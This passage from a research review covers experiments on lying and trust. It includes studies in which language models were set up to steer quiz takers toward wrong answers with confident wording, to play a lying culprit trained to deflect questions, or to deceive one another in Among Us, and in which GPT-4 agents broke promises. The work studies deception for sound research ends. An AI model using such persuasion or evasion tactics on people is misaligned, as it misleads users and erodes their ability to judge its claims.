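| Baseline | 14% | 28% | 24% |
| Fifth round counts ten times | 18% | 19% | 30% |
| One sender in ten is a program | 7.5% | 25% | 25% |
| Receivers know what senders earn | 14% | 19% | 25% |
| Game ends after round five | 14% | 5% | 18% |

When the fifth round counted ten times as much, the observed rate came close to the prediction, but only because it had fallen from the baseline when it should have risen. The equilibrium also requires every receiver with an honest-looking sender to turn cautious, but nowhere near all of them did in any version.

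Ettinger and Jehiel explain the results by supposing that about three quarters of players reason coarsely. A coarse receiver reasons like the one in the worked example and expects human senders to lie half the time in every round. After four true messages she thinks there is an 80% chance that the sender is a program, so she puts the chance of a lie in the fifth round at 10%. A coarse sender doesn't see that what he says now affects whether the receiver will believe him later, and he lies at random. The remaining quarter are rational. They wait until the fifth round to lie when they are senders, and they become wary in that round when they are receivers.

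On this account, about 27% of hostile senders should use the tactic, including a few who do so by chance. The match with the baseline is a weak test because Ettinger and Jehiel chose the share of rational players to fit it. The same share also roughly describes the receivers in several versions of the game, which is more convincing.

Ettinger and Jehiel's account fails in the version that ended after round five, where only 5% of senders used the tactic, little more than the 3% expected if senders had tossed a coin each round. They suggest that people may reason differently in a simpler game. The quota may also have mattered. In the long game, a sender had to send about ten true messages overall, so he gave up little by sending four of them first. In the short game, which had no quota, a sender who was honest for four rounds lost four chances to mislead. The tactic may therefore be most tempting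 to a sender who has to be honest much of the time.

Experience made receivers warier. In the last two baseline games, 30% of receivers who had already encountered the tactic turned cautious in the fifth round, compared with 3% of those who had not. When receivers knew what senders earned, the figures were 60% and 17%, and from the third game onwards the tactic was no more profitable than lying earlier. Some of these groups were small, but the results suggest that knowing a sender's motive helps people learn from being deceived. Knowing the motive did not protect them at first, since the tactic still paid well in the first two games.

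*How to Lie If You Must* (2025) describes a computational model of the same process, tested on data from an online experiment. In the model, a false signal works only if the receiver trusts the sender enough to accept it. Attempts to deceive her easily destroy that trust, while consistently true signals build it. The study calls this "strategic honesty", because the sender can exploit the trust later. In the model, a person who lies all the time is therefore less dangerous than one who lies rarely and at the right moment.

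### What receivers believe about the sender

People can be right about how often others lie and still lose money by underestimating how large the lies are. Beck showed this with a game between advisers and investors. The adviser knew the best amount to invest, from 0 to 100 coins, and told the investor a figure that might be false. The adviser earned half a coin for every coin invested. The investor gained half a coin for each coin up to the best amount and lost half a coin for each one beyond it. Both knew these rules, so investors could see why an adviser might exaggerate. Sixty-two students at the University of Kassel played ten rounds, with a new partner each time and no feedback until the end.

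Advisers lied in 78% of cases, and investors suspected a lie in 78%. But advisers overstated the best amount to invest by 148% on average, while investors thought the overstatement was only 56%. Investors also suspected that a fifth of the messages were too low, when only about 1% were. On average, they invested 89% too much. These percentages look extreme partly because the best amount was sometimes only 10 coins, so advising 50 counted as a 400% overstatement. Even so, an experiment that recorded only whether advisers lied and whether investors suspected it would have found the investors' beliefs perfectly accurate.

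Beck reports that each side's beliefs about the other predicted its behaviour. Investors who thought the adviser had lied by more tended to depart further from the advice. They were especially wary of high figures, and once the advice reached 85 coins, higher advice no longer led to higher investment. Advisers who expected investors to invest less than advised overstated the best amount in 92% of cases, compared with 56% for the other advisers. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect investors to discount what they say, which gives investors good reason to do so.

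These are correlations, and players may adjust the beliefs they state to justify choices they have already made. Beck has some evidence against that, at least for the advisers. Their expectations of mistrust predicted their lying five rounds later, but their lying did not predict their later expectations.

Zhang, Moisan and colleagues (2022), in *Truth-Telling in a Sender–Receiver Game*, changed the sender's motive directly. The receiver chose between a safe card, worth 20 points to her, and a risky card, worth either 36 or 4 with equal probability. Only the sender knew the risky card's value. He always earned 30 points if she chose the safe card, so he wanted her to choose it. If she took a risky card worth 36 to her, he earned 20 points in one condition and nothing in the other, so he would lose 10 or 30 points by telling the truth. Both players knew the possible payoffs, and each of the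 95 pairs played 60 rounds.

Senders lied more when they had more to lose by telling the truth. In the first round, before any feedback, 15 of 24 senders hid a good risky card when honesty would lose them 30 points, compared with 6 of 19 when it would lose them 10. Receivers told that the risky card was worth 36 were also less likely to take it when the sender had more to lose by being honest. This fits cheap-talk theory, which predicts that receivers believe messages less as the players' interests diverge.

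The receivers' response was odd, however, because the message "36" went against the sender's interest in the costly condition, where he wanted the receiver to take the safe card. She had more reason to doubt him when he said that the risky card was worth 4. Receivers may have become generally suspicious of a sender with a strong motive to lie, without working out which lie would serve him. Some may also have taken the safe card out of kindness, because it gave the sender 30 points instead of none. Receivers who had been more generous when dividing points with a stranger did take the safe card more often.

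In a second experiment, 227 participants knowingly played against computer programs. One of the programs that acted as receivers usually did the opposite of what the sender's message recommended. When senders gave up little by being honest, they learned to tell this program that a poor card was good so that it would take the safe one, reasoning much like Sutter's senders.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, other participants received messages from a program that hid a good risky card either 20% or 80% of the time. When a program called the card good, receivers were about equally likely to take it whichever program sent the message. Taking it was the right choice in both cases, so this doesn't show that they failed to notice which program was lying. Each program called a bad card good only 10% of the time, so a "good" message was true 89% of the time from the mostly truthful program and 67%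 of the time from the mostly deceptive one. Receivers needed only a 50% chance to gain on average. The programs differed much more when they called the card poor, and there receivers did distinguish between them to some extent. They ignored the warning and took the risky card more often when it came from the deceptive program, whose messages were least reliable in this case.

### Punishing a lie and forgiving it

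These receivers had to decide whether to believe a message. Other experiments measure behavioural tolerance, or how people treat someone they already know has lied. In an experiment by Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness, one player announced what she intended to do before the game, and the other player could pay afterwards to reduce her earnings. Players were more willing to punish an unfair act when it followed a lie than when it followed an honest message. They therefore seem to have objected to the lie itself as well as to the money they lost.

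Zhang and colleagues cite similar results from games in which a receiver could punish only by harming herself too. In one, receivers could reduce both players' earnings to zero, and they were more willing to do so after a deceptive message. Because this kind of punishment is costly to the receiver, it is clearer evidence of disapproval than refusing to deal with a liar again, which may be simple caution.

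Lies also seem to make trust harder to repair. In 2006 Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow studied a repeated trust game in which a partner first let the participant down and then behaved well. A consistent run of trustworthy behaviour restored trust if the partner had only kept the money, but trust never fully recovered if he had also deceived the participant, even when he apologised, promised to do better and kept that promise.

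### Lies that raise trust

This result seems to conflict with *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015), which found that some lies make people trust the liar more. (Emma Levine is a different researcher from Timothy Levine, who proposed truth-default theory.) In the experiment, the sender saw that a coin had landed on heads and told the receiver either "heads" or "tails". If the receiver then named the correct side, the sender got $2 and the receiver got nothing. If the receiver named the wrong side, the sender got $1.75 and the receiver got $1. By lying, the sender gave up 25 cents so that the receiver could have a dollar.

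Afterwards the receiver learned what the sender had known and how much each message would have paid. She could then keep another dollar or pass it to him, in which case it became $3 and he could return half or keep everything. Of the 121 participants, 56% of those who had met the generous liar passed the money, against 32% of those who had met the selfish truth-teller. In a second study with 257 people, the lie had benefited somebody else, and 39% still trusted the liar against 21% for the truth-teller, so gratitude could not explain the result. The effect also held when the lie earned the sender a little extra money.

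In these comparisons, the lie was kind and the truth was selfish, so they cannot separate the effect of lying from the effect of kindness. In a further study, Levine and Schweitzer changed the payoffs so that telling the truth could also be the generous choice.

| What the sender did | Participants who passed him money |
|---|---|
| Told a generous lie | 48% |
| Told a generous truth | 47% |
| Told a selfish lie | 24% |
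| Told a selfish truth | 26% |

A partner's lying made almost no difference to how much money people risked, while a partner's generosity nearly doubled the share who passed the money. A larger study with 974 participants found the same pattern. It also included people who did not know what their partner had done, and 47% of them passed the money, compared with 69% of those whose partner had been generous and 25% of those whose partner had been selfish.

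The trust game mostly tests whether people expect someone to treat them well. Levine and Schweitzer call this benevolence-based trust, as distinct from integrity-based trust, the belief that someone keeps to principles such as honesty. To measure integrity-based trust, they designed a game in which one player reports whether the amount of money in a jar is odd or even, and can profit by lying. The other player can rely on the report, earning $1.50 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or pay to verify it, which leaves her with $1 either way. She can expect to earn more by relying on the report only if she thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to be true.

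Their final study used both games. Each of 457 participants learned about a sender who had either told four lies that helped the receiver or told the truth all four times at the receiver's expense. In the trust game, where participants risked money on the sender's goodwill, 57% passed money to the helpful liar and 40% to the truth-teller. In the new game, where they decided whether to believe the sender's statement, 37% relied on the liar's word and 57% on the truth-teller's.

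This distinction explains much of the conflict with the 2006 experiment. The deceptive partner in that experiment lied for his own gain, which gave participants reason to doubt both his goodwill and his honesty, whereas the helpful liar gave them reason to doubt only his honesty. But the distinction cannot explain all of the conflict, because the 2006 experiment also measured trust with a trust game. If lying affected only integrity-based trust, participants in that game should have forgiven a selfish partner who lied as easily as one who did not.

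One possible answer is that people also see a selfish lie as a sign that the liar lacks goodwill. In the study of 974 people, participants rated selfish liars as less benevolent than selfish truth-tellers, at 2.5 against 3.4 on a seven-point scale, although they were about equally unlikely to pass money to either. A lie told for gain may look more deliberate than selfishness alone. It is also harder for a liar to make amends, because the other person has to believe the apology or promise.

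The conditions were unusually favourable to the generous lies, because participants learned exactly what the liar had known, what he had given up and whom he had helped. In ordinary life, someone who discovers a lie often has only the liar's word that it was well meant.

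## Trust and promise games with openly artificial partners

People playing a game against another person can guess at that person's motives by thinking about their own. When they play against a machine, they may not know whether it wants anything or whether cheating it would be wrong. Many experiments on this subject use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

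People tend to cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine than with a human, a difference researchers call the machine penalty. A player may defect to protect herself because she expects the machine to defect, or she may expect it to cooperate and see no harm in taking advantage of it. Only the first motive is distrust, and researchers cannot tell which motive she had from how often she cooperates.

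### The machine penalty

People might cooperate less with a machine because it plays badly or because they know it is a machine. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, published by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues in 2019, separated these two explanations. In the experiment, 698 people recruited online played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner. Half played with another person and half with a learning algorithm called S++. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and misinformed the rest.

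Participants cooperated 46% of the time with the algorithm and 41% with people. The algorithm rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of defection, which kept its partners cooperating while cooperation between people declined. But participants who believed they were playing a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, whether or not the belief was true. The algorithm therefore did better than a human when its partners thought it was human, but lost that advantage when they knew it was a bot.

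The label made no significant difference in the first round. In the second and third rounds, participants were less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot, whatever it had done so far. If they had simply expected a bot to cheat, the gap should have been clearest in the first round, although a small gap may have gone undetected there. The gap did not disappear with experience over 50 rounds. "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice," said Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*. Another 190 participants read beforehand that people seem to do better if they treat the bot as a human, but they behaved no differently.

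*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports a game that nearly 2,000 people played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, they decided how many of their tokens to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Each token in the pool earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the person who gave it. Every player was human, but the researchers told some groups that each member's three partners were machines. Those groups contributed less, by an estimated 2.4 to 4.0 tokens per person per round. The label must have caused the initial gap, which may then have widened as members responded to one another's low contributions.

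Participants who believed that only one or two of their partners were machines contributed as much as participants who believed that all their partners were human. One human partner may have been enough to make people behave as they would among humans.

Contributions rose when players could either reward or punish one another, but the penalty disappeared only when they could do both. Makovi and colleagues found a possible reason when they looked at the data afterwards. When only rewards were available, participants who had just received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to cut their next contribution, as if checking whether they could earn the same reward for less. They stopped doing so when punishment was also possible, so the cuts look more like opportunism than fear of being cheated.

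### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which cheating a machine could lose a real person money. ChatGPT sometimes made a decision on behalf of a participant, who received whatever it earned. When the use of AI was open, the other player made two choices, one for if the person decided and one for if ChatGPT did. The main experiment had 2,905 participants and five games, four of which appear below.

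| Choice | A person decides for the partner | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the partner in a trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperating in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Making the most common choice in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, so a player who wants money has no reason to defect unless she doubts that her partner will cooperate. The drop from 76% to 70% suggests that some people expected less cooperation from ChatGPT. Participants also rated the AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans.

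Participants also cared less about treating the other side fairly. In the trust game, they returned less money when ChatGPT had decided to trust them than when a person had. They already had the money, so distrust cannot explain this. In a questionnaire, they said they were less concerned about equality when the AI decided, even though the same person would gain or lose either way. Distrust and less concern for fairness both seem to contribute to the penalty. One weakness of the design is that participants chose for both cases side by side, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

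The penalty vanished when participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. In this condition, people handed ChatGPT about 41% of their decisions and expected others to use it too, but they still behaved much as they did towards humans. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues asked whether people might accept a policy of letting bots pass as human to improve cooperation. People would have to agree to it in advance, because a bot that asked permission would reveal that it was a bot. Such a policy would make the deception licensed, in the sense used here. But Dvorak and colleagues avoided the penalty without a false label, by telling people that a machine might be involved.

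### Evidence of greater trust in machines

*We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) reviewed more than 110 experiments on human–machine interaction and described their findings as seemingly inconsistent. One difficulty is that a player's choice in the prisoner's dilemma reflects both what she expects her partner to do and how she wants to treat that partner. *Human-Robot Trust and Cooperation Through a Game Theoretic Framework* (Paeng, Wu and Boerkoel, 2016) used a game that separates the two. In each of 16 rounds, both players had ten coins and chose how many to entrust to the other. Each also chose whether to keep the coins the other had entrusted to them or return them at double the value.

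All 229 participants played against the same program, but the researchers told half of them that their opponent was human and half that it was a robot. The program kept a player's coins only after the player had defected twice in a row, except that it also defected once in round eight if it had not yet defected. Participants entrusted more coins to the supposed robot. After the betrayal in round eight, they tended to regain their trust in the supposed robot but not in the supposed human. They returned coins to both at nearly the same rate.

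The first result comes from a test of how the number of coins changed over the 16 rounds, so it is better evidence that trust developed differently than that it was higher throughout. In a companion paper, Wu, Linder and colleagues (2016) also report that people came to trust robots more completely. A possible reason comes from a survey in which people who thought they were playing a robot mostly said they wanted to collect coins, while those who thought they were playing a human mostly wanted to win. Players who want to beat a human opponent may assume the opponent wants to beat them too, while a robot may not seem to want to win.

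Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested a different expectation, that a machine will play well, using a guessing game known as the beauty contest. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. A player who expects the others to guess 50 should guess lower, and if everyone repeats this reasoning indefinitely, they all choose zero.

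The 72 students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero rose from 4% against students to 15% against the models. Students always played the humans first, so some of the change may have come from thinking longer about the game. Without the one session that began with the relevant human game, the difference in average guesses shrank to about four points and was no longer statistically significant.

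Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to zero and four mentioned cooperation. The evidence that people expect cooperation comes from those four students, in a game where choosing zero together earns no more than agreeing on any other number. The students who expected perfect reasoning were wrong about these 2023-era models, both of which chose 50. Their mistake did not hurt their results, since any guess below 50 would have beaten two players who chose 50.

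Expecting a machine to be rational could make people less likely to cooperate with it. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a rational player who cares only about its own score defects.

### A promise from a robot, a box or a person

None of these games let the machine make a promise. In *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction* (Cominelli, Feri and colleagues, 2021), 162 people in Pisa listened to a message from one of three partners before deciding whether to trust that partner. The partners were a humanoid robot with a lifelike female face, a box with lights and a speaker, and the actress whose recorded voice both machines used.

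If a participant chose "Out", the game ended and both players received €5. If she chose "In", the partner decided whether to roll a die. If the partner rolled, it received €10, and the participant received €12 unless the die came up 1, in which case she got nothing. If the partner did not roll, it received €14 and she got nothing. Choosing "In" earned her €10 on average if the partner rolled, so it had a higher expected payoff than "Out" whenever she thought the partner was more than 50% likely to roll. The partner could earn €4 more by breaking a promise to roll, and a participant who got nothing could not be sure whether the partner had broken its promise or the die had come up 1.

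About half the participants heard a promise, such as "Choose In and I will Roll. You have my word." The others heard a message with no promise, such as "Good luck!"

| Partner | Chose "In" after a message with no promise | Chose "In" after a promise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 76% | 84% | 80% |
| Computer box | 74% | 79% | 77% |
| Person | 54% | 68% | 60% |

Trust in each partner was somewhat higher after a promise, but none of these differences was statistically significant. With only about 50 people per partner, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. Cominelli and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a robot's promise raises trust among people who see the robot as very human. Among participants who rated the robot as relatively human-like, all 10 who heard a promise trusted the robot, compared with 11 of the 13 who heard none. That is a difference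 of two people. The researchers also used one-sided tests and had not registered the comparison in advance. Participants rated the robot after making their choice, so trusting it may have made it seem more human.

The higher overall trust in machines is better supported, but it may have more to do with the actress than with people in general. She wore the robot's hair and clothes, kept her face blank and spoke only the scripted lines, which may have made her seem odd. A machine also has no obvious use for an extra €4. If participants thought the robot had no reason to cheat, cheap-talk theory would predict more trust in it, with or without a promise.

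### Whether a robot can betray anyone

Betrayal aversion is another reason to trust a machine, if people think only a person can betray them. In *Trust in Humans and Robots*, Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018) studied feelings as well as money. Each investor could send up to $10 to a partner, the researchers tripled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner was a person, a robot acting for nobody, or a robot whose earnings went to another participant. The robots copied decisions that people had made in the same situation, so the odds of being repaid were similar.

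Schniter and colleagues expected social emotions such as anger, gratitude and guilt to be weaker towards robots, and frustration and contentment to depend only on a player's earnings. On this view, anger is a response to signs that someone cares too little about one's welfare, which makes it the closest of these emotions to feeling betrayed. An investor who lost money to a robot might therefore be frustrated without feeling wronged.

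The social emotions differed between human and robot games, depending on what each side had done and whether another person was affected, but frustration and contentment did not. People invested similar amounts in all three kinds of partner. This seems to count against betrayal aversion, but kindness could have cancelled out its effect, since investors may also send money to be kind and have less reason to do so when a robot is acting for nobody.

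How people respond after a machine lets them down is less clear. In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, by Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, participants lent money to a person or a small robot that collected boxes in a virtual maze and promised them a return. In two of the five rounds they got back less because the partner had performed badly, gathered boxes that benefited only itself, or, for no visible reason, returned less than it had promised. The study found no difference between reactions to the person and to the robot, and participants lent more to the robot over time. But only 44 people took part, about seven for each combination of partner and failure, so the study could have detected only a very large difference.

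### Agents that sometimes break their word

The largest promise experiment seems to suggest that people prefer a machine that is not perfectly honest. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 Chinese students play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Each player sent two messages before choosing whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they earned 70 points each, and if both defected, they earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the other earned 10.

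Some students played one another, and the rest played agents built on the language model GPT-4. The agents had one of three personas. A "cooperative" agent cared about its partner's payoff as well as its own, a "selfish" agent cared only about its own, and a "fair" agent valued fairness but put its own interests first. The researchers did not tell the agents whether to keep promises. The table gives results for the half of the students who knew whether their partners were machines.

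| Partner | Agreements the partner broke | Agreements participants broke | Partner's trustworthiness (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 45% | 45% | −0.6 |
| Fair agent | 10% | 57% | 1.5 |
| Cooperative agent | 0% | 68% | 2.4 |
| Selfish agent | 72% | 79% | −1.4 |

Participants cooperated about as often with fair agents as with people, and 13 percentage points less with cooperative agents than with fair ones. They still showed some machine penalty, breaking more agreements with fair agents than with people. Cooperation rates were similar largely because participants made agreements with fair agents in 88% of rounds, compared with 76% with people.

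Wang and colleagues also plotted participants' cooperation against how often their agents broke promises. Participants cooperated more with agents that occasionally broke promises than with those that never did, and least with those that often did. However, the curve combines all three personas. Agents that never broke a promise were mostly cooperative ones, and those that often did were mostly selfish ones. The personas could also differ in the messages they wrote and the impression they made, so the curve cannot isolate the effect of a broken promise or establish that people tolerate or even respect a little deception. A better test would use one persona and randomly vary how often it kept its promises.

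The groups were not fully comparable either. Students who knew they were playing fair agents took part in Xi'an, and those who knew they were playing people or the other agents took part in Kunming. In the other half of the experiment, students knew only that their partners might be machines or humans. Cooperation in the fair-agent and cooperative-agent groups then differed by just four points, which was not statistically significant, though these two groups also came from different cities.

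The trust ratings are evidence against the idea that broken promises are attractive. Participants rated the agents that always kept their word as the most trustworthy, yet broke 68% of their agreements with those agents. They had little reason to fear being cheated by agents that cooperated every time. Defecting against such a partner is exploitation, since it earned the participant 10 extra points and left the agent with 60 fewer.

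Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2021 and called it "algorithm exploitation". Their participants expected AI partners to be as cooperative as people but took advantage of them more than they did of people. In Jayasekara and Prisse's *Intrinsic Honesty and Trust in AI* (2025), participants first decided whether to trust an AI, and then whether to repay an AI that had trusted them. The most socially oriented AI partner received the most trust and the least repayment.

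Exploitation alone does not explain why fair agents got more cooperation. Breaking an agreement earned a participant 10 extra points if the agent cooperated and 30 if it defected. A selfish participant therefore had slightly more to gain by defecting against a fair agent, which occasionally defected, than against a cooperative one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents encouraged a norm of cooperation by behaving more like people, who cooperate but stop when they expect nothing in return. In their data, the strongest predictor of a participant's cooperation was her estimate of how many other participants cooperated. They call this estimate a normative expectation, but it is a prediction about what others do, and people who cooperate may assume that others do too.

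It is also unclear how much the fair agents deceived participants. The model wrote its messages before it chose its move, so it could have agreed to cooperate and then changed course. That would break a promise, but it would be a lie only if the agent already meant to defect when it agreed. Experts who read the model's written reasoning attributed most of these broken promises to caution about being cheated or a dislike of unequal payoffs. Participants also met a new agent in every round and never had to decide whether to keep dealing with one that had let them down, so the experiment did not measure behavioural tolerance of a known deceiver.

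### Cooperation and belief

These games show fairly well what people expect a machine to do when money is at stake, but they show much less about when people believe what a machine tells them. A participant in the prisoner's dilemma could defect even when certain that an agent would keep its promise. Using cooperation to measure belief in Wang and colleagues' experiment would have made the agents that never broke their word seem less believable than the fair agents that sometimes did.

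The choice between "In" and "Out" is a better measure, because choosing "In" pays only if the partner is likely enough to roll. But most participants in Cominelli and colleagues' study trusted the machines even when the machines had promised nothing, so the choice mostly reflected what participants expected of the partner rather than belief in what it said.

A promise also differs from a report of fact. A listener judging a promise to roll a die mainly needs to know the speaker's goals and whether it keeps its promises. If a chatbot says a blood result is normal, the listener also has to consider whether it misread the result or left something out. The machines in these games did not tell participants facts that only the machines knew, and the researchers had not set them up to mislead, as other researchers have done in experiments with AI players and advisers.

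## Games in which an AI tries to fool people who have been warned

Researchers have also had AI systems try to mislead people who know they might be misled. Knowing this could help people tell true messages from false ones, or it could only make them more suspicious of messages in general, so researchers need to record how people respond to true messages as well as false ones.

### A quiz with a persuader

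Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured both in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 888 people online to take a ten-question quiz on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Each question had two possible answers, and quiz takers earned money for correct ones. Of the 888, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one. The 354 human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

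Quiz takers knew that their partner could be "another human participant or an AI" and that its input "may or may not be helpful". This mild warning left out that the partner might be trying to mislead them and that about half of its steering would be toward wrong answers.

| Partner | Followed true steering | Followed false steering | Gap | Correct after true steering | Correct after false steering |
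|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 43 points | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 50 points | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, by about 3 points when it steered people towards the truth and 10 points when it steered them away. People picked their partner's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong, by 43 points with Claude and 50 points with humans. Much of this difference could come from what they already knew, since quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% right. A person who ignored her partner completely would have picked the partner's answer about 70% of the time when it was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 40 points.

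Separating persuasion from prior knowledge requires comparing the partnered groups' accuracy with the solo group's. Liu and colleagues scored accuracy separately from compliance, and the two measures do not match exactly. Accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points when Claude steered people toward the right answer and fell by 15.1 when it steered them toward a wrong one. Human persuaders moved it by 7.8 points either way. Accuracy has more room to fall from 70% than to rise, so odds give a fairer comparison. People working alone had odds of about 2.4 to 1 of choosing the right answer. Claude roughly doubled those odds, to 4.7 to 1, when steering toward the right answer and roughly halved them, to 1.2 to 1, when steering toward a wrong one. Human persuaders raised the odds by a factor of 1.5 and lowered them by a factor of 1.4.

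On average, then, a persuader's words influenced people about as much when they were false as when they were true. People's ability to tell the difference came almost entirely from what they knew before the chat began. These figures average over people and over questions of different difficulty, so some people may still have caught some lies.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four experiments on repeated conversations with advisers. True claims were more persuasive than false ones only when participants could discuss them and were already confident of the true answer. When participants lacked that confidence, advisers argued for false claims as successfully as for true ones.

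About half of the steering was toward wrong answers, so its benefits and harms nearly cancelled out. Averaged over both kinds of question, people with a human partner got 70.2% right, the same as people working alone, and people with Claude got just under 69%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an AI consultant argued for a randomly chosen verdict on claims about COVID-19, and the judges' accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

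Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. They recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the earlier human persuaders on trivia and illusions only. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek's false steering 34.7% of the time, against 28.2% for humans. Its small lead in true steering, 91.9% against 89.8%, was not statistically significant. A new group who took the quiz alone got 75.3% right. Relative to that group, DeepSeek's true steering raised accuracy by 8.3 points and its false steering lowered it by 17.5 points, which is also the larger effect when measured in odds.

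### Why Claude persuaded more people

Liu and colleagues attribute part of Claude's advantage to the conviction it expressed. They counted maximizers, words such as "completely" and "totally". Claude used them at a higher rate than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them more. Claude also hedged less and wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for humans, but neither difference clearly explained its success.

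In a model that included five text features, maximizers accounted for only about 1.4 points of the roughly 8-point lead. The researchers also did not vary the wording at random, so maximizers may just accompany something else that persuades people. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

### Compliance over ten questions

Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders. Compliance with Claude then fell by about one point per question, which would leave a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek started about 7 points ahead of human persuaders, and compliance with it fell by 0.8 points per question. Compliance with human persuaders did not change.

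When Claude argued for a wrong answer, compliance fell by 1.6 points with each question, or about 14 points over the quiz. When it argued for the right one, compliance fell by less than half a point with each question, which is too little to distinguish from chance. It looks as if people got better at telling wrong arguments from right ones, and Liu and colleagues suggest that they became more resistant to the wrong ones.

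However, part of the difference may come from where the two rates started. People followed true steering about nine times in ten, so only strong doubt would have lowered that rate much. When the fitted trends are converted to odds, the odds of following Claude fell by about a third for true steering and by a little under half for false steering. The researchers tested whether compliance fell faster with the models than with people, not whether it fell faster for lies than for truths.

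A further analysis suggests that some quiz takers became suspicious of Claude in general. These people remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, so they had probably noticed that it was unreliable. Compliance with Claude was 72.6% before such an experience and 60.5% after it, counting its arguments for both right and wrong answers. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference, with compliance at 60.0% before and 59.1% after.

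It is unclear why people held an error against the AI but not against a person. Liu and colleagues suspect that quiz takers noticed the models' repetitive style and came to see it as a persuasive tactic. They had a later Claude model examine the transcripts, and it counted about five repetitive features per conversation from each AI and three from the humans. The explanation is tentative because they did not plan this analysis in advance and relied on a language model to do the counting.

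In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants adjusted to an adviser's quality only when they received explicit feedback on the right answers. The two findings are compatible if knowledge can replace feedback. A quiz taker who is sure of one answer can check her partner on that question and apply any doubts to questions she cannot check. Someone who asks an AI only about unfamiliar subjects cannot check it this way.

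### Two agents, one of them lying

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game in which the player questions two AI agents about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. The player knows that exactly one agent is the culprit and has permission to lie, and can ask each agent up to four questions before choosing which to "shut off". General suspicion does not help, because a player who distrusts both agents equally can only guess. The choice therefore directly tests whether the player can tell the culprit from the other agent.

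Visitors to an Italian science festival started 467 games over three days and finished 415. They identified the lying agent in 235 of those, or 56.6%. If every game were independent, visitors who were only guessing would have less than a 1% chance of producing a result this far from 50%. But visitors shared a computer and could replay the game, so some people may have contributed several results.

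Players' favoured tactics did not seem to help. In 65% of games they asked both agents much the same questions, which made no clear difference. In 37% they accused an agent directly, and they won 50.6% of those games, compared with 60.2% of the others. Players who asked about specific facts of the case also did slightly worse, perhaps because both agents knew the facts equally well. Using all eight questions did not help either. Players chose their own tactics, so the accusations may have come from people who were already struggling.

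The agents' style gave better clues to which one was lying. The lying agent hedged in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful one, and it asked questions back three times as often. Its answers were also slightly shorter. A simple statistical rule that combined these signs identified the liar in 75.6% of games. Even choosing the agent that used fewer words would have identified the liar 60.8% of the time.

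This comparison is somewhat unfair to the players. The rule came from hundreds of games in which the liar's identity was known, whereas a player learned who had lied only after making her choice. The signs may also be specific to this game. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the researchers told the lying one to divert the conversation if the player asked how it had committed the act or what it was doing at the time, so some of its evasiveness may reflect those instructions rather than how lying models generally behave. In the quiz, Claude hedged less than the human persuaders, so a reader who took hedging as a sign of lying would have been misled.

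In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026), language models played 1,100 rounds of the hidden-role game Among Us against one another. They deceived mostly by equivocating rather than telling outright lies, and did so more under social pressure, but it rarely improved their chances of winning.

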